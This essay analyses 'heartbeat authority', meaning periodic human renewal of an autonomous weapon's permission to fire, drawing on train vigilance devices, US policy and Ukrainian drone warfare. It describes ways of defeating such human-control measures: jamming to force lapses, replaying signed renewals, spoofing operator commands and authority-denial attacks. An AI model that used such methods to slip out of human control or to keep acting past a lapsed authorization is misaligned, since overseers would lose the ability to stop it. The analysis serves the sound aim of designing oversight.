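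Each level decides something it can reasonably judge. The government considers whether to fight at all, the commander considers whether the bridge still matters, and the operator considers who is on the bridge now. A minister could not sensibly make the operator's decision every ten minutes, and the operator is in no position to decide whether the country should fight.

The length of the highest permission determines how long an isolated unit can keep fighting after a war has ended. If the government agrees to a ceasefire on Wednesday but can't reach the brigade, the commander and operator could keep renewing in good faith until midnight on Friday. A shorter political permission would reduce that risk, but a brief loss of contact with the capital could then disarm the whole district. Another risk is that an operator who sees two senior signatures above the renewal button may assume the important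 decision has already been made.

The longer permissions at least leave time for deliberation. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Before deploying an autonomous system, commanders would work through its decisions in simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones, then settle what it may do. This suits the upper levels well, but the operator still needs the ten-minute renewal to check whether the scene has changed since the commander signed.

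### What the rules and proposals require

An expiry ends a permission once. Periodic renewal obliges a person to keep acting, on a schedule, for as long as the permission is to continue. American policy and the recent proposals contain several kinds of limit, but none of them contains that obligation:

| Rule or proposal | Limit in time | When a person must act again |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | A period that matches the commander's and operator's intentions | When the weapon can't finish within its limits, unless it ends the engagement |
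| US Senate committee's draft (2026) | No fixed period | On no schedule, though people must be able to intervene |
| Oktenli's check at the moment of action (2026) | A short wait before each high-stakes action | Before each such action |
| Map cells with ceilings on autonomy (2026) | A set period for each cell | After expiry, to restore the wider autonomy |
| Canadian radio-controlled locomotive (1995) | 60 seconds | Every 60 seconds |

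Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. It calls for enough testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete engagements within a period and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 version, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that it limited only time and that the 2023 revision added the limit on area. He reads the passage as ruling out weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

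The directive sets no maximum period, so a commander who intended a weapon to operate for a week could comply with it. The weapon needs further input only if it cannot finish the job within its limits. Heartbeat authority would comply with the directive, but so would authority with a single expiry.

Another change in 2023 makes expiry more important. The department exempts certain defensive weapons from its special review by senior officials if an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment. Scharre notes that the exemption used to apply only where people were at the same site and could, for example, shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. It now also covers weapons defending a base from somewhere else. If the link to such a weapon fails, there may be nobody nearby to switch it off, but a permission that lapses by itself would stop it from firing.

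The 2023 wording may not last. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hasty revision, including one that would limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

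CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the new version to cover the software that assigns targets to many weapons as well as the weapons themselves. That software might need an expiring permission of its own, because a message sent to one vehicle does not stop the software from passing the same target to another vehicle whose permission is still in force.

Congress has considered writing some of these requirements into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill, finished on 10 June, would require human supervision, a means of intervening or ending an operation, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. A lapse in authority to fire could serve as one of the Senate's fail-safes,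 but the draft emphasizes human intervention, which is of little help when people can't reach the weapon.

Oktenli's first article comes closer to a working mechanism. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a limited time and abort unless it had the necessary authority. Low-risk actions, such as moving or collecting more sensor data, could go ahead without a human. A strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. A human would then decide at the most important moment, but each approval would need a working link and a prompt answer. This could be combined with heartbeat authority, so that the ten-minute permission covered ordinary engagements and the riskiest ones also needed explicit approval.

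The second article would tie a permission to the evidence behind it. If the sensor picture, the target track or the version of the AI model changed before the weapon fired, the authorisation would no longer be valid, even if it could otherwise have run for several more minutes. This improves on a time limit alone, which stays the same whether the bridge is empty or full of people. However, it relies on the weapon's sensors to detect the change.

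### Map cells and their relatives in service

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argues that jamming and the pace of fighting in Ukraine have made human approval of each attack unworkable as the main safeguard. Carey proposes that commanders instead divide the map into cells and set a temporary limit on weapons' autonomy in each one. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, they might let a suitably certified drone choose its own targets. In a cell with a hospital, only systems with a higher certification could do so, and the rest would need direct human control.

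The drone would carry this map from launch and change its behaviour as it crossed a boundary or reached a set time. Its onboard clock and inertial navigation, which calculates position from the drone's own movements, would keep working under jamming. Inertial navigation becomes less accurate during a flight, so Carey would bar a drone from operating autonomously in any cell where its possible position error was too large. When a cell's period expired, the drone would drop to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new designation.

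This permission lasts for a fixed period, and nobody has to renew it during that time. Its main advantage over heartbeat authority is that an enemy can't end the permission by jamming the radio. The disadvantage is that nobody has to look at the cell again before the period ends. If civilians take shelter there an hour into a four-hour period, the drone's permission remains valid for three more hours, and jamming may prevent the commander from withdrawing it. Heartbeat authority would stop the drone much sooner in that case, but it would also stop many drones whose cells were still empty.

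Carey's proposal builds on methods that armed forces already use. On warships with the Aegis combat system, the commander chooses a set of engagement rules, called a doctrine, and the system acts within it without needing approval for every interception. Commanders also use kill boxes, areas on a map grid where they turn permission to attack on and off at particular times. An Aegis doctrine stays in force once chosen, and a kill box can have a timetable, but neither gives permission that lapses unless someone keeps renewing it.

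Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any weapon in service works that way. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), and details of how a weapon's permission expires would help anyone trying to jam it.

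## How often should authority be renewed, and for how many weapons at once?

A long interval between renewals lets a weapon keep attacking based on an old decision, but a short one leaves a commander with many weapons too little time to think about any of them. A slow-firing weapon usually allows an interval that avoids both problems, but a fast-firing one may not, even if the commander has no other weapons to supervise.

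### Two-thirds of a mile

Under the alerter rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, when a train is moving at 20 miles an hour or more, the number of seconds between prompts is 2,400 divided by its speed in miles per hour. This keeps prompts two-thirds of a mile apart, because 2,400 seconds is two-thirds of an hour. The rule allows a 10-second tolerance, so at 60 miles an hour the distance can range from half a mile to five-sixths of a mile. Below 20 miles an hour, the interval is fixed at 120 seconds, and the tolerance allows 110 to 130.

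Britain's device, as Mok describes it, waits 60 seconds at any speed and then gives the driver 5 seconds to respond.

| Speed (mph) | US interval | Distance in the US interval | Distance in Britain's 65 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 seconds | 0.33 miles | 0.18 miles |
| 20 | 120 seconds | 0.67 miles | 0.36 miles |
| 40 | 60 seconds | 0.67 miles | 0.72 miles |
| 60 | 40 seconds | 0.67 miles | 1.1 miles |
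| 125 | 19 seconds | 0.67 miles | 2.3 miles |

The table makes the American rule look slightly better than it is, because only the British distances include the driver's time to respond. Even so, a fixed time is laxer for fast trains, which can do the most damage, than for slow ones. Mok considers it far too long at 125 miles an hour. A longer interval is easier to defend where something else limits the harm, as on British main lines, where a separate system automatically brakes a train at a red signal.

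Even when the interval is set by distance, a train can travel some way before the alerter checks the crew. At Hoxie, the last 44 seconds before the collision fell within a 53-second interval. At the Red Oak train's speed of 23 miles an hour, the formula gives 104 seconds, so an alerter set that way would have sounded about nine seconds before the collision. The Federal Railroad Administration accepted that this would not have saved the crew. When it shortened the interval for slow trains, it still cited the accident as an example of how a few seconds can matter even at low speed.

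The formula also counts only the distance a train travels before the alarm starts. During a 23-second alarm like the one Rohter and Jacobius tested, a train at 30 miles an hour travels about a fifth of a mile and one at 60 travels nearly two-fifths. The faster train also needs a much longer distance to stop. To keep the total distance constant, the formula would have to shorten the interval to allow for the alarm and the braking.

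### Counting engagements instead of miles

For a weapon, the equivalent of miles run is the number of engagements, each of which is one attack on one target. In the worst case, the commander renews permission, the scene changes a moment later and nobody can reach the weapon. It can then go on attacking until the lapse takes effect:

worst-case engagements = (interval + warning period + time to halt) × engagements per minute

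The warning period adds time only if the weapon may still fire during it, as a train keeps running while its alarm sounds. A prompt that reaches the commander before the permission expires adds no time. The time to halt covers shells already in the air and attacks too far advanced to break off.

Suppose the armed vehicle at the bridge has a ten-minute interval, a one-minute warning period in which it may still fire, and half a minute to halt. If it can attack one target every five minutes, the worst case is 11.5 × 0.2, or 2.3 engagements. With the same timer, a gun that defends a base against drones and can attack six targets a minute has a worst case of 11.5 × 6, or 69 engagements. Both rates are only illustrations, but they show that a ten-minute interval can't be judged without knowing how many targets the weapon can attack in that time.

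The worst-case calculation has to use the highest rate of fire the weapon can sustain. A gun that sits idle for most of the day has a very low average rate, but a false alarm could make it fire continuously until its permission lapsed. If it carried ammunition for only 40 engagements, the worst case would be 40 engagements.

A government or commander could instead start from the number of engagements they were prepared to accept on an outdated permission:

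longest interval = engagements accepted / engagements per minute − warning period − time to halt

If three engagements are acceptable, the vehicle's interval can be 13.5 minutes. The gun reaches three engagements in 30 seconds, but its warning period and halt take 90 seconds, so no interval is short enough. Cutting the warning to 5 seconds and the halt to 3 would allow an interval of 22 seconds, but a timer that short would cause frequent false lapses on a poor radio link.

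The formula counts all engagements equally, although one attack on a bus is worse than three on abandoned tanks. It doesn't determine how many to accept, but anyone who uses it has to choose a number and defend it.

### The time each decision takes

If a commander needs *W* seconds to judge whether each of *N* weapons should keep its permission, then:

shortest interval = *N* × *W*

If one operator renews authority for 20 weapons and needs 45 seconds for each, the renewal interval can't be shorter than 15 minutes. A one-minute interval would leave 3 seconds per weapon, which is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to find the right target on the screen. Carey argues in a Lieber Institute article that an operator who approves a machine's targets in seconds is not exercising judgment. The same applies to an operator who renews a weapon's permission to fire that quickly.

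Even 15 minutes is unrealistic, because it assumes that the commander works without a pause and has nothing else to do. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) calculated what happens as people get close to working without a pause. They used recordings from a NASA experiment in which 12 licensed pilots handled radio calls for four or 12 simulated air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. An exchange with air traffic control took about 14 seconds on average. Saephan and Sadler then ran 1,000 half-hour computer simulations for each fleet size from four to 12.

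| Aircraft per pilot | Share of time busy | Average wait before a call | Longest queue, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the number of aircraft made the average wait nearly ten times as long. In the researchers' model, calls arrive at random and the pilot deals with one at a time, which gives:

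average wait = time per task × share of time busy / (1 − share of time busy)

As the pilot's busy time approaches 100 per cent, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. Earlier research cited by Saephan and Sadler found that people controlling several unmanned aircraft perform worse when busy less than 40 per cent or more than 70 per cent of the time. Workloads for fleets of six to ten aircraft fell between those figures.

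Keeping a commander below 70 per cent lengthens the shortest interval:

shortest interval = *N* × *W* / 0.7

For 20 weapons at 45 seconds each, that is a little over 21 minutes.

The air taxis are a close match for the armed vehicle, since each one occupied about 7 per cent of the pilot's time and a 45-second renewal every ten minutes would occupy 7.5 per cent of the commander's. On that basis, one commander could look after at most nine vehicles. But radio calls follow a script, and the simulation allowed no time for switching attention between aircraft, so nine is probably too many. In the original experiment, pilots with 12 aircraft rated their workload close to the top of the scale, and mistakes such as using the wrong callsign were common even with four.

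A console could shorten queues by spacing renewals evenly instead of letting them arrive at random. The spacing would be lost whenever a radio failure made many permissions lapse together.

### From three aircraft to a hundred robots

In practice, the number of unmanned vehicles one person can supervise varies widely, mainly because the work each vehicle requires of that person also varies. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA reported in 2019 that military unmanned aircraft normally needed at least one operator each.

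Wisk (2026), a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi, announced in July that simulations with NASA had supported a ratio of one supervisor to three aircraft. Aerospace America reports that the simulations lasted four days. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* reports that the researchers measured response times, delays, workload and the supervisor's situational awareness. Wisk has a commercial interest in the result, so it is more likely to overstate than understate how many aircraft one person can supervise.

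At the other extreme, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In November 2021, at an army training site in Kentucky, one commander in a virtual-reality headset directed a mixed swarm of drones and ground robots through a mock town, where printed markers stood in for enemies and civilians. Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from sensor readings such as heart rate and breathing. About 3 per cent of the 12,181 usable estimates showed overload. In the busiest 35 minutes, when the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible for visiting officials, the figure was 16 per cent.

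Only two people served as commander, and both had helped to develop the system. The software estimated part of the workload from a model because an eye tracker would not fit inside the headset. More importantly for heartbeat authority, the commander mostly gave orders to groups. An order to survey a building went to a dispatcher program, which could choose the vehicles, and the opening plan on the busiest day launched dozens of vehicles with eight such orders.

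The longest unbroken overload on that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. It came after the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the mock enemy had disabled and how many drones needed new batteries. The commander could manage giving orders to a group but found it hard to learn what had happened to its members, and renewing authority depends on knowing what happened to them. The commander sent out 74 different vehicles in the first 35 minutes. Renewing each one once, at 45 seconds per vehicle, would have taken 55 minutes, while the drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

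Because operators have limited attention, Ukrainian units save it for the end of the flight. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly themselves along routes planned by software. One operator switches between them with a click and steers each by hand only in the final minutes. A battalion using this system doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't give the size of the groups. A cargo drone can also wait for its operator more safely than an armed one can.

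The number of weapons can also change suddenly, for example when one commander is killed and another takes over. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared partway through, and viewers had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell whenever the swarm grew by eight. Spotting a missing dot is much simpler than judging a target, and the viewers were recruited from an online panel. Still, a commander who inherits eight weapons at once is likely to need longer for each renewal, while the renewal interval leaves less time for each weapon. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to set a universal figure for a manageable swarm, because the limit depends heavily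 on the task.

### When no interval satisfies both limits

An interval is workable only if it is long enough for the commander to think and short enough to limit the harm. For the two illustrative weapons, with three engagements accepted and 45 seconds of thought per renewal, the limits are:

| | Vehicle, one engagement every five minutes | Gun, six engagements a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Longest acceptable interval | 13.5 minutes | 22 seconds, with the faster halt |
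| Shortest interval for 1 weapon | 1.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Shortest interval for 12 weapons | 12.9 minutes | 12.9 minutes |
| Shortest interval for 20 weapons | 21.4 minutes | 21.4 minutes |

One commander can renew the authority to fire for 12 vehicles but not for 20. Nobody can properly renew it for even one gun, because the decision takes longer than the renewal interval.

The figure of 12 depends on a generous allowance of three engagements per vehicle on an outdated permission. That allowance makes sense when the scene changes at one bridge, but if the commander is killed, all 12 permissions are out of date at once, and the vehicles could carry out 36 engagements between them. Applying the limit of three to all of the commander's vehicles together would reduce the number of vehicles to three, with an interval of about three and a half minutes. Each added vehicle would then take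 up more of the commander's time and use up more of the shared allowance.

Assigning fewer weapons to each person is the simplest remedy, but it requires many more people and doesn't help with the gun. A hundred vehicles would need nine commanders per shift at 12 vehicles each, or 34 at three each.

It would help if the gun's firing circuit enforced a five-minute gap between engagements, because the gun would then have the same limits as the vehicle. But it would be useless against a dozen drones arriving together, and stopping such attacks is the reason for having the gun.

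A narrower permission can help with both limits. If the vehicle may fire only at armoured vehicles on a stretch of road with no houses, the commander has less to check. If that cut the time for each renewal from 45 seconds to 15, one commander could supervise 37 vehicles instead of 12. A cap of three engagements per renewal would also meet the harm limit at any rate of fire. But the gun could use all three in half a minute and then be unable to fire for at least the 45 seconds the commander needed to decide on the next renewal. A cap also does not keep the permission current, since the third engagement could come hours after anyone last checked.

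### One renewal for the whole group

The remaining option is to let one renewal cover many weapons. If a single 45-second decision covers all 20 vehicles, the shortest interval falls from 21 minutes to about one. Carey supports something similar, arguing that changing each weapon's settings separately quickly becomes impractical for a fast-moving swarm.

Whether the saving is real depends on where the vehicles are. If all 20 are guarding the same bridge, the commander can look at the bridge once, and a bus driving onto it is a reason to stop all of them. If they are guarding 20 different bridges, the commander still has 20 scenes to check, and a 45-second group renewal gives each one just over 2 seconds. The workload limit should therefore count separate scenes:

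shortest interval = number of separate scenes × *W* / 0.7

For 20 bridges the answer is again 21 minutes, however many weapons one button renews. Carey points out that the right settings can change from one block to the next, which is a good reason to keep the groups small.

Large groups also make it more likely that a renewal is wrong for somebody. Suppose that, in any one interval, there is a 2 per cent chance that the scene at a given bridge has changed enough for permission to end. If the bridges are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 has changed is:

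1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

A commander who renews authority for the whole group without checking would be wrong about at least one bridge a third of the time. Refusing to renew it would disarm 19 vehicles that should have stayed active. The commander could avoid that by leaving out one vehicle, but would have to know which one.

Software could look for the changes and alert the commander. *GURU* proposes a similar division of labour, in which people set the aims and limits, authorise actions and deal with exceptions while the aircraft do the rest. This has some support in aviation. Saephan and Sadler report that a NASA working group has suggested that workload depends on how many exceptions need a human, not on how many aircraft there are.

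For permission to fire, though, managing by exception changes what a renewal means. A commander who examines only the bridges that software has flagged lets the other weapons stay active because no alarm has reached the console. If the software fails to detect the bus, the lack of an alarm keeps the weapon active, which is the arrangement that heartbeat authority was supposed to replace.

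## Where does the comparison with trains fail?

A railway can stop a train whenever there is doubt about the driver, because a stopped train rarely hurts anyone. A weapon that holds fire may leave people undefended, and an enemy can force it to hold fire by jamming the renewal signal. Someone who seizes the keys can also keep renewing permission on time. Well-chosen defaults for when permission lapses ease the first two problems but give up some control. Seized keys are a more fundamental problem, because a vigilance device tests only whether the operator can act, so it can't detect an unauthorized operator who responds on time.

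### When holding fire is dangerous

Braking is a reasonable default for nearly all trains when the driver collapses, though a few should keep moving, such as one on fire in a tunnel. Weapons have no such common default. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable risk for what the system is doing at the time. By that definition, an armed weapon is unsafe in transport but safe while it engages a target, "except to the enemy".

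The right default depends on which mistake would cost more. Holding fire is better if:

chance of a wrong attack × lives it would take > chance of a real attack × lives the weapon would save

Suppose a battery that protects a town from missiles loses contact with its commander overnight. If there is a one-in-five chance of an attack in which the battery would save ten lives, holding fire would lead to two deaths on average. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it shoots down an airliner with 150 people aboard, staying active would lead to 0.15 deaths on average. On these invented figures, the battery should keep defending the town. A month into a ceasefire, the chance of an attack might be one in 10,000, and holding fire would then lead to only 0.001 deaths on average. The battery should now hold fire by default, but somebody has to remember to change the setting.

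A lapse in permission can also be evidence of an imminent attack. A train driver who stops responding has probably collapsed, but a battery may lose its link because the enemy is jamming it before a strike. Permission is then most likely to lapse when the town needs the battery.

Sensible defaults for three weapons might look like this:

| Weapon | Danger of holding fire | Default on lapse | Final limit |
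|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence battery | Missiles reach the people it protects | Fire only at missiles and drones heading for the defended area | A set number of interceptions or a few hours |
| Loitering munition | A target escapes | Choose no new target; finish an attack only on a target that a person chose | Fly home or to a preset area before power runs out |
| Ground sentry | Attackers get past it | Hold fire, keep watching and warn soldiers nearby | None, because it can wait |

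The case for letting the battery continue is strong. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring a human to approve every interception during a mass drone attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. Heartbeat authority is less demanding, since one ten-minute permission covers every interception in that period. The danger is that the permission could lapse during an attack. The commander could therefore sign a reserve permission in advance, narrower than the ordinary one but longer, which would take over when the ordinary one lapsed. This is a built-in exception like the one at Bedlam Quarry, so the crew would need a switch at the battery to end it without using the radio.

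A loitering munition can't wait indefinitely, but if its authority to fire lapses, that seldom leaves anyone undefended. A lapse is harder to handle when an attack is already under way. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Ukraine uses autonomy to continue an attack after a human has chosen the target and jamming has cut the link. Carey writes in a Lieber Institute article that the human contribution ends at "lock-on", often hundreds of metres from impact. At 25 metres a second, a munition covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. If the operator's choice of target expired after a minute, the munition could finish its dive but would have little time to do anything else.

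The Department of Defense recommends something close to this. When communications fail, a weapon should not select targets that no human has approved, and approvals already given should expire after a period that suits the mission, which the guide leaves the designer to set. The guide also warns that a weapon that neutralises or destroys itself should not leave unexploded ordnance behind, so dropping the munition in an empty field is worse than returning it to base.

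The default is easiest to choose for the sentry, because an army can accept losing a machine. But soldiers asleep behind it may rely on it as much as the town relies on the battery. One answer is to give a soldier at the post a wired switch that renews the sentry's permission to fire on the ground immediately in front. An enemy can't jam a wire from a distance, and the soldier can see what the sentry is about to shoot at.

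### Losing only part of the permission

All three weapons would keep navigating and sensing after the lapse. Someone has to design this behaviour, because a machine that loses its instructions doesn't necessarily stop. The Department of Defense describes an aircraft that would fly out of range because nobody had programmed a return point, and an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped and which then spun in circles until it ran out of fuel.

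In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli divides the permission to fire as well. Some classes of target could stay permitted as long as several independent onboard sensors agreed about them, and others would need fresh confirmation from outside. The weapon would lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence had failed. A partial lapse of this kind restricts the commander less than a complete one, which should also reduce the temptation to write a renewal script.

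Permission to keep sensing can still cause harm, however. A drone that has lost permission to fire can send a target's position to an artillery battery, which then fires on it. If the commander let the drone's permission lapse because civilians had arrived, the artillery hits them instead. The artillery's permission to fire therefore needs to depend on the same judgment.

### An enemy who causes the lapse

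Railway equipment fails by accident, so its failures aren't timed to do the most harm, but on the Ukrainian front both sides often cut radio links deliberately. One Ukrainian regiment says it suppressed 696 Russian drones by electronic means in 19 days, about 37 a day (Euromaidan Press, *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days*). Carey cites estimates that drones dominate a belt 15 to 25 kilometres deep, where jamming routinely cuts the operator's link. Fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that nobody can jam, now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, *20% to 70%*, 2026).

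Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, is more optimistic, finding that Ukraine's small-drone forces have withstood interference with their control links by adapting. The figures in these sources count drones, not minutes of lost contact, so they can't supply the loss rates that the false-lapse formula needs. They do show that a design that treats a lost link as a rare fault will fail quickly at the front.

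The main military objection to heartbeat authority is that an enemy who knew the rule could create a safe zone by jamming the renewal signal. If the enemy brought a jammer to the bridge, the vehicle's permission to fire would lapse, and its weapon would hold fire while a column of tanks crossed, even though it still worked.

Events over Kyiv lend the objection some support. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes the adviser Serhii Beskrestnov, who says that two jamming zones over the city block attack drones that rely on radio or satellite navigation, but autonomous ones still get through. In this case, though, the safe zone protects residents of a city under attack, so a safe zone isn't always bad.

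Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking navigation, sensors and communications. Leaving a weapon with full authority does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". Oktenli thinks it is better to plan useful work the weapon can still do when its evidence is poor.

This reply works better for Oktenli's own scheme than for heartbeat authority. Oktenli would reduce permission when the weapon's evidence about its target gets worse, and a weapon that can't tell a tank from a bus should plainly hold fire. But a jammer that blocks only the radio doesn't affect the vehicle's cameras. Under heartbeat authority, the vehicle would lose its permission because nobody can correct it, even though it may still be identifying tanks perfectly well. The safe zone is therefore a real drawback of heartbeat authority, and how serious a drawback is still an open question.

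The safe zone created by jamming is smaller than it first appears. If the commander renews a ten-minute permission every eight minutes, the vehicle has between two and ten minutes left when the jamming starts, and six on average. An enemy column that starts jamming as it reaches the bridge therefore has to wait for the permission to expire, while starting earlier gives warning. Continuous jamming also makes the jammer easier to locate. The safe zone protects the enemy only from weapons whose permission depends on radio. A drone on a fibre-optic cable can still receive renewals inside the zone, as far as the cable reaches.

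These answers fail far behind the enemy's front, where no cable reaches and jamming may last for hours. There, an army could use Carey's fixed periods, which need no link, and accept that nobody can withdraw permission early, or it could keep autonomous weapons out of the area. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times, argue that an adversary's conduct does not release a state from its own duties under the laws of war. They are answering the claim that an arms race makes autonomous weapons inevitable, but the point applies to jamming too. If an army can't take the required precautions in a jammed area, it may not attack there, even though the enemy caused the jamming. However, the law does not list a ten-minute renewal among those precautions.

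### Why permission should return slowly

The enemy can also control when the link comes back. Oktenli describes a loitering munition that has lost its radio link and satellite position while smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. It has correctly given up permission to attack. Then the link flickers back, or a target track steadies for a few seconds. If one good reading restores full permission, the enemy can use short bursts of interference to switch the weapon off and on. Someone who wanted to discredit its owners could stop the interference only when a civilian lorry that looked military was in view.

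Some Russian drones turn back when they lose their signal, and a Ukrainian unit takes advantage of this. Its commanding officer says in Laichter and Moroziuk's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026) that the unit jams a drone until it turns round, stops jamming so that it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. The drones' rule governs movement, but a rule governing permission to fire would have the same weakness if permission lapsed when the signal was lost and returned when the signal did.

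Oktenli's remedy is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". A failed condition should remove permission at once. Permission should return only when one or more of these conditions holds: good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh approval. Engineers call this hysteresis. For example, a thermostat may turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 so that it doesn't switch every few seconds.

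Slow recovery makes the weapon easier to disarm. Suppose the vehicle whose console sends a link heartbeat every five seconds suspends its permission to fire after 15 seconds of silence. An enemy who jams the link for 20 seconds in every minute blocks four heartbeats in a row, leaving a 25-second gap that is long enough to suspend permission.

- If permission returns with the first heartbeat, the vehicle loses it for 10 seconds a minute and can fire for the other 50.
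- If permission returns only after a clear minute, it never returns, although the enemy is transmitting for just a third of the time.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an authority-denial attack, in which an adversary repeatedly triggers losses of permission without trying to gain any for itself. The paper recommends responding immediately only to confirmed integrity failures and corroborating ambiguous signs first. It also suggests limiting each loss of permission to the tasks that the bad evidence affects.

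For the vehicle, the same distinction suggests stopping immediately after a forged message or a failed clock, but continuing through short losses of the link. If permission ends only when the commander's renewal expires, jamming for 20 seconds a minute does not end it, because the next renewal gets through in the other 40. The enemy would have to jam continuously for minutes to disarm the vehicle. The drawback is that a stop command may also have to wait for a pause in the jamming.

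*GATE-DT* (2026) measured fast loss and slow return of authority in a retail system that limits what automated software may do when data look unreliable or an attack is under way. Once the system had detected a problem, it cut the software's authority within 24 to 61 milliseconds. After the problem ended, full authority took 56 to 118 seconds to return. Under several disruptions at once, the system delayed 4.1 per cent of legitimate actions, and it prevented about 2.2 unsafe actions for each extra legitimate one it delayed. The experiment did not test different recovery times separately, so it does not show how slowly authority should return. Delaying a military interception also does far more harm than delaying a parcel.

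Oktenli accepts that no single recovery rule suits every weapon. A crew beside a missile-defence battery could restore the battery's permission to fire within seconds of checking the radar. A munition near civilians should need a new order from someone who has seen current pictures, and the vehicle at the bridge should need a complete renewal. Old orders are particularly dangerous when contact returns. The Department of Defense considers a drone that receives an order to fire just before its link fails and it turns for home. Once the link is restored, the drone and its weapons should go to the planned or expected state, so the drone must not simply resume the old order.

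### Forged, delayed and forced renewals

Nobody has much to gain by faking a train driver's pressure on a pedal, but an enemy who could impersonate a commander might keep a weapon firing after its owners wanted it to stop. The Ukrainian officer in Laichter and Moroziuk's article says that the unit poses as the operator of enemy drones and sends them false commands. For a time it could tell a drone to disconnect and reconnect, and the drone would disconnect, fail to reconnect and fall to the ground. Faking commands seems harder than jamming. Schwennesen judges that Russian forces are much better at drowning out signals than at systematically faking them.

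The signature and serial number on each renewal stop an enemy from forging, altering or reusing it, but not from delaying it. Suppose the vehicle's permission runs until 14:10, and at 14:08 the commander sends a renewal that lasts until 14:18. The enemy records it near the console while jamming the vehicle, so the vehicle doesn't receive it. The commander hears no acknowledgement, assumes the vehicle stopped at 14:10, and sends the ambulance across the bridge at 14:11. At 14:12 the enemy transmits the recording. The vehicle accepts it because its signature is valid, its serial number is higher than any the vehicle has received, and it has six minutes left.

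The commander must therefore count from the last renewal sent, whether or not the vehicle acknowledged it, and hold the ambulance until 14:18. Alternatively, the vehicle could send the console a random number and accept only a renewal that contained that number and came back within a few seconds. A recording would then arrive too late. This needs a working link in both directions, and the vehicle's transmissions may reveal its position.

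Signatures and serial numbers don't help once an enemy has captured the console with its key inside. If firing also requires a physical token that the operator carries, or a code that the operator remembers, the enemy has to capture the operator too. The Department of Defense also wants firing to require at least two independent, validated messages in the right order, each resulting from a separate action. This protects well against accidental firing but does little against coercion, because an officer under threat can press two buttons as easily as one.

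A duress code is meant for an officer who is being forced to renew permission. The officer types a second code that looks like the ordinary one, the console displays a normal renewal, and the vehicle receives an order to hold fire. If the captor jams the message, permission lapses anyway, so the code fails safely. But a captor who can see the vehicle will soon notice that it has stopped firing, and one who knows that duress codes exist can threaten the officer in advance. The officer also has to remember a rarely used code while under threat. The code doesn't protect against an officer who has changed sides.

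Coercing the officer who renews permission to fire is useful only to a captor who wants the weapon to keep firing. An enemy who wants it to stop can kill the officer or jam the link. With forced renewals, the permission's area and target limits still apply unless the captor also controls the commander who set them. The person most likely to control both the officer and the commander is someone senior on the weapon's own side, rather than a foreign soldier.

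### A driver shares the crash

A vigilance device relies on a fit operator to try to prevent an accident. Train drivers have a strong reason to try, because they sit at the front of the train. Even so, the crews at Red Oak and Hoxie fell asleep.

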